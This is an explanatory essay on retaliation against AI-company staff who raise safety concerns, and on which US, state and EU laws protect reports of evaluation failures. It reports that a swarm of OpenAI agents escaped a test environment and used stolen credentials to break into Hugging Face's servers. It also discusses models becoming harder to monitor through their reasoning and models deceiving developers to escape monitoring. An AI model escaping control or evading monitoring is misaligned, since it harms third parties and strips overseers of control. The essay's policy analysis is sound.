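In the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former staff of AI companies asked the companies for four promises. The companies would drop agreements that forbid criticism of their handling of risks. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They would let staff criticise them openly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected, and would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after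 other routes had failed.

The request for an independent recipient went beyond what US law protects. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Neither gave employees a recipient outside the company, and current board members held many of the committee's seats.

In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). They alleged the agreements required staff to get the company's permission before talking to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower award. Such terms would probably have broken the SEC's rule against impeding tips, as KBR's warning to its witnesses did. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected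 disclosures. The complaint does not appear to have led to a public SEC case.

A group of senators also wrote to OpenAI that month. Their letter, posted on Senator Schatz's website, noted that OpenAI's code of conduct for suppliers required strict non-retaliation policies and asked whether OpenAI followed the same practices itself. They also asked whether it let independent experts test its systems before release.

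### An executive and a disputed discrimination claim

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and told colleagues that the company's safeguards against child-exploitation material were not good enough. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She said the allegation was false, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

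The public evidence can't settle this dispute. Companies have good reasons to keep discrimination complaints private, so outsiders can't compare her treatment with that of other managers who faced similar complaints. In court, that comparison would probably matter more than whether she was right to doubt the safeguards.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task.

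OpenAI brought in METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate the incident. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they got six days of access, which critics thought too short. METR published its findings on August 26. When Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked OpenAI to explain the incident, the company cited the two groups' independent assessments, according to a later letter on his office's website.

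Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during that investigation. Mikita Balesni, another safety researcher, also worked on it. OpenAI dismissed both on October 1, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

#### How the investigation of the three began

On September 1 the news site The Information described a design for OpenAI's Astra model that improves its performance but leaves less of its reasoning visible. Many AI models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and safety staff read this "chain of thought" for signs of cheating or deception.

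According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes the Wall Street Journal's reporting, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. In September, its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at Redwood, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages.

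OpenAI had reasons to worry about spies as well as leaks. A few weeks earlier, police had arrested a man accused of bugging one of its meeting rooms. California law generally stops employers from demanding workers' personal messages, but it makes an exception for messages they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation.

The disappearing messages are hard to interpret, because some people use them to hide something and many others use them only to limit the damage if their phone is stolen. If these messages were about company matters, their deletion also destroyed evidence that might have cleared the people who sent them.

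#### What each of them says happened

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account on October 8 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source of the article and said it had damaged their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for models whose reasoning people can't monitor. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of that leak.

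Each of them gives a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

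Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He had been working on commitments between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, which would have been hard to do without talking to other companies. According to the letter, he coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

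Wang said she was told the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. She said that she had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it had not done so, and that she reported her mistake to the executive within minutes of clicking on a sensitive message. By her account, she disclosed nothing outside the company, so her case is further from whistleblowing than the other two.

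OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its information policies, but gave no details. It did not link the firings to METR or to Hugging Face. In its public statement, it said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to Chan, it added that its work depended on being able to trust its staff.

#### Whether the policies were clear

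The three dispute the word "clear". They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time", and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood at the time. They also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups.

A dated written policy, Korbak's messages to METR and any approvals Balesni got from his managers would do much to settle this, but none of these is public. OpenAI may have documents that show a clear breach and may be keeping them private to protect the information it says the three mishandled. But it gave the three little in writing to answer. They wrote that rumours inside the company accused them over a shared board-level memo, which nobody had raised with them.

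Even if Korbak followed every rule, he might have no legal claim. Permission to talk to METR would show that he did not break company policy, but it would not make those conversations protected disclosures.

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, commented a few days after the firings, before the three had published their account. Nolan quotes him as saying that California protects staff who raise concerns with the government or inside the company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He said he had no firm opinion on the firings.

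There is a good argument for his view, since anyone can set up a safety organisation and a private group has no power to order a company to fix anything. But few government offices can examine a frontier model as well as METR can, which is why OpenAI invited it in. An evaluator that receives only company-approved information can also miss the result an employee thinks is wrong.

The three researchers could have reported to government offices. In the week OpenAI fired them, California's attorney general sent the company an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. His office would have been a protected recipient for a report of a suspected violation of law. It is unclear whether any of them had such a violation to report, since the concerns in their letter are mostly about the direction of the technology.

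#### Were they punished for being right?

Nobody seems to dispute their main technical concern. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly described the readability of models' reasoning as "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in its paper on GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor.

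OpenAI's chief scientist held the same view, so it is less likely that the company fired the researchers simply for holding it. As with Andreas Georgiou's deficit figure, the dispute is over who had the authority to share information, and a company can win such a dispute without showing that the researchers were wrong.

Koch and his co-authors, some of whom support AI whistleblowers, see hypocrisy in the timing. On September 12, Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea. On September 29, two days before the firings, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an outside auditor.

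The timing is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it doesn't prove a motive. A company that gives evaluators formal access has a reason to stop informal sharing. It could also use that reason as a pretext for firing staff who were telling evaluators too much. The three worried that OpenAI would use their firing to cut METR's access, and their letter asked the company to keep its promise. The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November, with METR among the assessors, partly meet that request.

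#### Congress responds

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Casar wrote to Altman about the firing of three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they set a deadline of November 13 for answers to 11 sets of questions. As members of the minority party, they had no power to compel a reply.

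The lawmakers also raised an earlier warning that bears more directly on evaluation failures than the firings do. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August reply to Casar had not mentioned these warnings.

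The breach gives some support to the two employees. So does a test that OpenAI announced on the day of the lawmakers' letter. The company replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours in advance. Engineers who already know what an attack looked like can design monitors to catch it, so the replay probably overstates how much warning the company could have had in July. But it does suggest that better monitoring could have found warning signs at the time.

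None of the three researchers appears to have sued OpenAI.

### Suits against other employers

Three suits filed in the summer of 2026 could let judges examine disputes of this kind. Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in June, and Traci Eto sued the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, in July. Also in July, Briahna O'Neill sued Wisk Aero, which is developing a self-flying air taxi, over cuts to required software testing. If an aviation rule required the tests, she can point to a specific breach, which most employees of AI companies can't do when they think an evaluation was too short.

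### How AI companies have retaliated

| | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Daniel Kokotajlo | Ryan Beiermeister | Korbak, Balesni and Wang |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What they disclosed | Weak security; a brainstorming document | His loss of confidence in OpenAI | Doubts about child-safety safeguards | In dispute; Wang says she disclosed nothing |
| To whom | Board members; three outside researchers | The public | Colleagues | METR and other safety groups, by Korbak's and Balesni's accounts |
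| Did later evidence confirm it? | No public finding | The contract terms he objected to were real | No public finding | OpenAI agrees that its models are getting harder to monitor |
| Legal instrument | Dismissal for leaking | Threat to his shares under a contract | Dismissal for alleged discrimination | Dismissal for mishandling information |
| What protected them | Nothing | Press coverage | Nothing | Nothing so far |
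| Outcome | No known suit | OpenAI dropped the terms within weeks | No known suit | No known suit; questions from Congress |

OpenAI dismissed six of these seven people, including Izmailov, who is not in the table. In five of those cases, its stated reason was a leak or the mishandling of information. Prosecutors charged none of them, and OpenAI is not known to have sued any.

AI companies do sue over secrets in other circumstances. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken its secrets to a job at OpenAI. A company can claim damages when a rival gains from its secrets, but usually not when a researcher talks to a nonprofit evaluator. Tesla spent more than two years suing Martin Tripp and recovered $400,000. A suit would also let the researcher's lawyers demand internal test records, which a company accused of hiding bad results would rather not hand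 over.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, spoke publicly and was invited to testify. An employer cannot threaten to dismiss someone who has already left, though it can still enforce a confidentiality agreement or sue over trade secrets. It can also threaten the person's shares, but since 2024 doing so has risked the kind of publicity that made OpenAI retreat. By resigning, Coxon lost access to any tests Anthropic ran afterwards.

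## Which laws would protect a report of an AI evaluation failure

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni say OpenAI fired them over what they told outside safety groups, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI knew of no law that protects such conversations. Staff who take the same information to a manager or a government office have a better claim, especially in California, where SB 53, the first US state law on the most capable AI models, took effect on January 1, 2026. No court appears to have ruled on its protections for staff, so it is unclear how judges will read the ambiguous parts.

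### Who California protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives its main protections to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) if the theft leads to injury or property damage, and a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

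Someone who tests models for biological-weapons knowledge or for deception clearly does this work, but an engineer who measures coding skill may not. Nor may a product manager who notices that a published score doesn't match the test log. The Act doesn't specify how much of a job must involve these risks, and it doesn't mention contractors or former employees.

Staff who don't qualify can still report a breach of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 expressly leaves in place. The contributing-factor standard applies there too. But the general law covers reports of lawbreaking, so it gives little protection to someone who warns of a danger when no rule has been broken.

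### What a covered employee can report

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" either that the company's activities are dangerous or that the company has broken the Act.

The danger must be "specific and substantial" and must result from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The model must contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

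Few warnings would meet that definition. An OpenAI employee who had foreseen the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would have needed good reason to think that one such attack could injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Ten attacks costing $200 million each would not qualify, although the total damage would be $2 billion.

An employee who reports a breach of the Act doesn't have to show any danger. The Act forbids frontier developers to make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage it. Developers with revenue over $500 million also may not make false statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban applies to any statement, so it should cover both filings with the state's Office of Emergency Services and published system cards. An employee who reports a false evaluation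 result is therefore reporting a breach if the result concerns catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

Many evaluations do not meet that condition. A company that inflated its model's score on a mathematics benchmark, or understated how often a chatbot gives children harmful answers, would probably not breach SB 53. The employee would have to rely on section 1102.5 and identify another law that the false claim broke, such as California's rules on false advertising.

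### Who may receive the report

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, to a federal authority, to anyone with authority over the employee, and to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Covered employees can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline.

The Office of Emergency Services is missing from that list, although it receives the companies' risk summaries and runs the state's incident reporting system. An employee who told this office that a summary was false would have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency.

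Attaullah Baig's suit failed at first because the law he used didn't cover warnings about privacy. SB 53 doesn't require the federal authority that receives a report to have any power over AI, so a covered employee could report a false result from a biological-weapons evaluation to the SEC and be protected even if the SEC did nothing with it.

The Act exempts these reports from California's public-records law. The attorney general may pass them to other officials, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the staff reports received and reviewed, which may give researchers their first official count of reports from AI staff.

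Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously within the company. A good-faith belief is enough to use this channel. The company must send the employee monthly updates and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline in 2024, but the law now requires one, and a director who has received a report can't easily claim ignorance later. The company is still the only recipient, while "Right to Warn" had called for an independent one. If only three people ran a test, a report about it also reveals a lot about who wrote it.

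### What a covered employee can win

A temporary court order may be the most useful remedy for someone who has just lost a job, because a full case can take years. Walter Tamosaitis waited five years for a settlement, and Trevor Murray's case against UBS lasted fourteen. A judge must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the staff protections, and must consider how the case might frighten colleagues into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. A researcher who got her job back under such an order might also regain access to the tests.

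The order can't stop the company from disciplining her for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". In most of the OpenAI dismissals, the company cited leaks or mishandled information. If her company gave a similar reason, a judge would have to decide early whether it was unrelated to her claim.

An employee who wins under SB 53 can recover lawyers' fees, but the law sets no sum for lost pay or shares, so she would have to claim those under other California law. Only the attorney general can sue to fine a large developer for a false statement or a missing document, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the shares Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers at nearly $2 million, about twice the maximum fine for one violation.

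SB 53 also bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. A non-disparagement agreement that only barred public criticism of the company could still be allowed, because the Act doesn't protect public criticism. The Act also doesn't ban arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private decision-maker. If developers use them, some of the first cases under SB 53 may end without a public ruling.

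### Did late changes weaken the law?

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, December 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credited the Act with recognising that staff need a secure way to report concerns and reminders of their rights, but still found it inadequate. Sayidali and colleagues object to the Act's catastrophic threshold, pointing out that federal law has for decades protected government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger, and that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic.

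A California Assembly committee analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors and Anthropic among its supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. After the amendments of September 5, 2025, the California Legislature's analysis still described the bill as creating "enhanced whistleblower protections". *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) presents those protections as an answer to concerns that staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had raised.

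The supporters' best reply is that a clause preserves section 1102.5, which lets staff outside the narrow definition report a breach. That works for an engineer who finds a false result, but not for a researcher outside the safety team who thinks an accurate, published result shows a serious danger, because the company has broken no law by releasing the model. The critics are right about her, and even a covered employee in her position might not meet the threshold.

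### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier AI models, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) reports that a May 2025 draft would have barred retaliation against staff who reported a "substantial risk of critical harm". The governor then had the bill rewritten to follow California's law, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* reports that the amended version has no whistleblower protections. The National Law Review says the Act bans retaliation, but its wording matches the earlier draft, so it is probably describing that version.

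*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final amendment to March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment also dropped a yearly outside audit. Because the RAISE Act does not ban retaliation, staff in New York have to use the state's general labour law, which protects reports to a supervisor or public body about lawbreaking or about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law may protect a warning about a lawful but dangerous release better than SB 53 does.

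Illinois went further than either state. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act's section on staff nearly copies California's but adds the state's emergency agency to the permitted recipients of reports.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* creates an AI law that gives individuals no right to sue over violations. But it also adds a clause to the state's general Whistleblower Act, which employees can sue under. The clause bars retaliation against an employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the AI law, and it doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. The older clauses on lawbreaking and danger in the same section each list who may receive a report, so a judge could conclude that the new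 clause covers a report to METR or even a newspaper. A company would argue that lawmakers can't have meant to protect every leak. No one can test the question in court until the law takes effect.

One of the older clauses protects a report to a supervisor in an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor tells the employer about it. This appears to cover a report to an evaluator under contract to an AI company. The employee must believe in good faith that the company is breaking the law or causing a substantial and specific danger. She could not keep the report secret from the company, because the clause protects her only if the evaluator tells the company.

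These rules will help only people whose jobs fall under Illinois law, which probably excludes most staff who run frontier evaluations. Covered staff will also be able to report fewer kinds of breaches at first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that companies don't have to comply with the rules on safety frameworks and audits until January 2028.

### Proposals in Congress

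Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Sayidali and colleagues consider the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, the strongest proposal for protecting staff. It would protect a report of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. It would cover reports inside and outside the company and ban arbitration clauses agreed to before a dispute. The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, like those Leopold Aschenbrenner described in his memo to OpenAI's board.

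In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Their amendment also protects contractors. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower provisions.

The defence bill stalled for reasons unrelated to AI. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in July over the war in Iran. The 50–46 vote to take it up fell short. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. According to the watchdog group POGO (2026), the Senate could still negotiate with the House using its committee's approved text. In mid-October Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House bill with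 that committee text.

The Senate had not debated its bill, so it had not voted on the amendment. Negotiators could still add the whistleblower text to the final version. None of the three proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026, and S. 1792 lapses when the current Congress ends in January.

A broad federal AI act would also reduce protection for California staff if it overrode SB 53 without protecting the same reports. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, which could matter for tests a company runs for the military.

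### The European Union

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The directive defines breaches to include conduct that is technically lawful but defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules. It protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff.

Under the directive, if an employee reports a breach and then suffers harm at work, the court presumes that the employer retaliated unless the employer shows that it had justified grounds. A person is not liable for disclosing a confidential document if they had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to reveal the breach, and no contract can waive these rights. On paper, these protections are stronger than SB 53's. But the directive works through national laws, which differ. Some of them list the EU acts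 they cover, and if a list does not yet mention the AI Act, a court may have to decide whether reports about it are protected.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It takes reports in any official EU language and lets people stay anonymous while they answer follow-up questions. The directive treats a report to an EU body like a report to a national authority, so staff don't have to tell their employer first. The AI Office can investigate the company, but only a national court can deal with the dismissal.

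The AI Act also gives staff different breaches to report, because it regulates how good a company's tests are as well as what the company states about them, while California mainly regulates the statements. Developers of the most powerful models must test them with methods that reflect "the state of the art" and document their tests and results for the AI Office. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold.

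The directive protects people who work in the EU. Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters have to rely on British law instead, because Britain has left the EU.

### Company policies, the White House accord and outside evaluators

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. That month, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and protection from retaliation. California courts can treat such a promise as part of an employment contract. But many US employees sign agreements that let either side end the job at any time, and these usually defeat a claim that the promise is part of the contract.

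A large developer's promise not to punish staff has more legal force if it is in the developer's safety framework. SB 53 makes breaking the framework a violation, so a company that broke the promise could face a state fine. A fired employee couldn't collect the fine, but she could report the broken promise as a violation of the Act.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company doesn't break the law just by ignoring it. If the company falsely claimed in public to be following the accord, an employee could argue that it was deceiving the public, which federal consumer law forbids. No court appears to have considered that argument.

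Arrangements with outside evaluators matter more to staff who run tests, because they put the evaluators in the same building. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The four groups OpenAI admitted in November work under protocols that cover conversations with employees.

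These terms mainly govern what the evaluators may see and publish. An employee who follows a written protocol can cite it if accused of leaking. The public record of Korbak's case contains no such document. But following the protocol doesn't legally protect the employee from dismissal. To protect staff, the access agreement or the employment contract would have to bar the company from punishing them for answering an evaluator's questions.

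Employee-like access doesn't make an evaluator an employee. SB 53 protects reports to "another covered employee" with authority to investigate, and a METR researcher working in Anthropic's office is employed by METR. A lawyer could argue that Anthropic had given her that authority, but the word "employee" makes that argument hard to win.

### How the law applies to the four test situations

The table compares a covered employee of a large developer in California with an employee in the EU whose company makes one of the most powerful models. Situation A is a knowingly false result, B is an omitted result, and C is a release after an invalid or shortened test. Situation D, telling an outside evaluator, has its own row. "Yes" means the wording of a law covers the report, and "depends" means it does so only if the company broke a particular rule. "Untested" means a court could reasonably decide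 either way. Courts have not yet tested the "yes" entries either.

| Who receives the report | California: A | California: B | California: C | EU: A | EU: B | EU: C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager | Yes | Depends | Depends | Yes | Depends | Likely |
| State attorney general | Yes | Depends | Depends | No | No | No |
| SEC | Yes | Depends | Depends | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Untested | Untested | Untested | Yes | Depends | Likely |
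| Outside evaluator (situation D) | No | No | No | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Press | No | No | No | Last resort | Last resort | Last resort |

The entries for US and EU laws aren't interchangeable because each law names the authorities that can receive a protected report. A California employee could use the AI Office's tool, but SB 53 protects reports to "a federal authority", which presumably means a US one. Section 1102.5 refers to "a government or law enforcement agency", and a court would have to decide whether that includes a foreign agency. An EU employee can send a tip to the SEC and perhaps earn an award, but US appeals courts have held that the retaliation rules in the securities laws don't protect people who work abroad.

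#### Situation A: a false result

Suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards if a model correctly answers at least 50 of 100 questions about biological weapons. The model gets 70 right, but a broken script counts only 30. The company publishes that score and releases the model without the safeguards. An engineer finds the fault and tells her manager.

If nobody had noticed the fault before the engineer did, the company may not have broken the ban on false statements, because SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. She is still protected if she had reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. If the company repeats the figure of 30 after she has explained the fault, it will find it hard to claim good faith. It is also running the model without safeguards that its framework requires, which is a separate violation.

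She could instead report to the attorney general or the SEC. If the false score also misled investors, the Dodd-Frank Act would protect her report to the SEC even at a private company, since fraud rules apply to private share sales too. Elizabeth Holmes, for example, was convicted of defrauding investors in a private company.

For an EU employee, the breach is clearest if the wrong score is also in the documentation the company keeps for the AI Office. If only the public report is false, she may have to argue that the company defeated the purpose of the rules.

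#### Situation B: a missing result

Suppose the company ran five tests for catastrophic risk, the model crossed a threshold in one of them, and the public report accurately describes only the other four. If the omitted test was part of the company's framework, SB 53 required a summary of it, so the report is incomplete. Telling a manager or the attorney general about the omission is then a protected report of a breach.

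The company will probably reply that the fifth test was exploratory and not part of the framework. The employee could then argue that describing four reassuring tests and omitting an alarming one is misleading, which the Act also forbids. She needs only reasonable cause to believe this. Her case would be stronger if test plans or emails from before the result showed that the team considered the test required.

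EU law has a similar gap, because the AI Act requires documentation for the authorities but not a full public account of every test. Staff can therefore report an omission from the documentation as a breach more easily than an omission from a system card.

#### Situation C: a bad test before a release

In California, protection in this situation depends on what the company has promised. If its framework commits it to a two-week test before every release and it stops after three days, it has broken the framework, and the law protects a covered employee who reports that to any of the listed recipients. If the framework promises only "appropriate" testing, the employee would have to show that three days could not reasonably count as appropriate.

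Companies write these frameworks themselves, so a vague one exposes them to less legal risk. They can also change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to check their claims. One drawback of this flexibility is that staff at a careful company with specific promises have more to report than staff at a careless company with vague ones.

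An EU employee can point to a rule about the testing itself. She could report that three days of testing fell short of the state of the art, and she would need only reasonable grounds for believing it. Experts disagree about what good testing requires, so the company could well be right, but she would be protected even then. In California, the same complaint would have to meet the catastrophic-risk threshold unless the company had broken a promise.

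#### Situation D: telling an outside evaluator

A California employee who gives an unpublished result to METR has no clear protection, even if the result shows that the company lied. If she also reported the result to her manager and was then fired, her report to the manager would be protected. But the company could claim that it fired her for talking to METR and would have done so whatever she had told her manager. If it proved that by clear and convincing evidence, she would lose her case. A report to the attorney general would also be protected, but it would not make talking to METR any safer.

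In the EU, a company can appoint an outside body to run its internal reporting channel. If it appointed its evaluator, a report to that evaluator would count as an internal report, and the EU whistleblower directive would protect it. Otherwise the directive wouldn't protect the report, because the evaluator is neither a public authority nor the public. The employee would have to rely on her freedom of expression, as Raphaël Halet did, and explain why she hadn't used the AI Office's reporting tool.

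#### Going to the press

Under the EU directive, an employee who has reported to an authority normally has to give it three months to act, or six in justified cases, before going to the press. A model can be in wide use long before then. An employee who believes the danger to the public is imminent doesn't have to wait, but she may have to defend that belief in court. In California, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects an employee's disclosure to a journalist, even if the company has published a result it knows is false and the attorney general has ignored her report.
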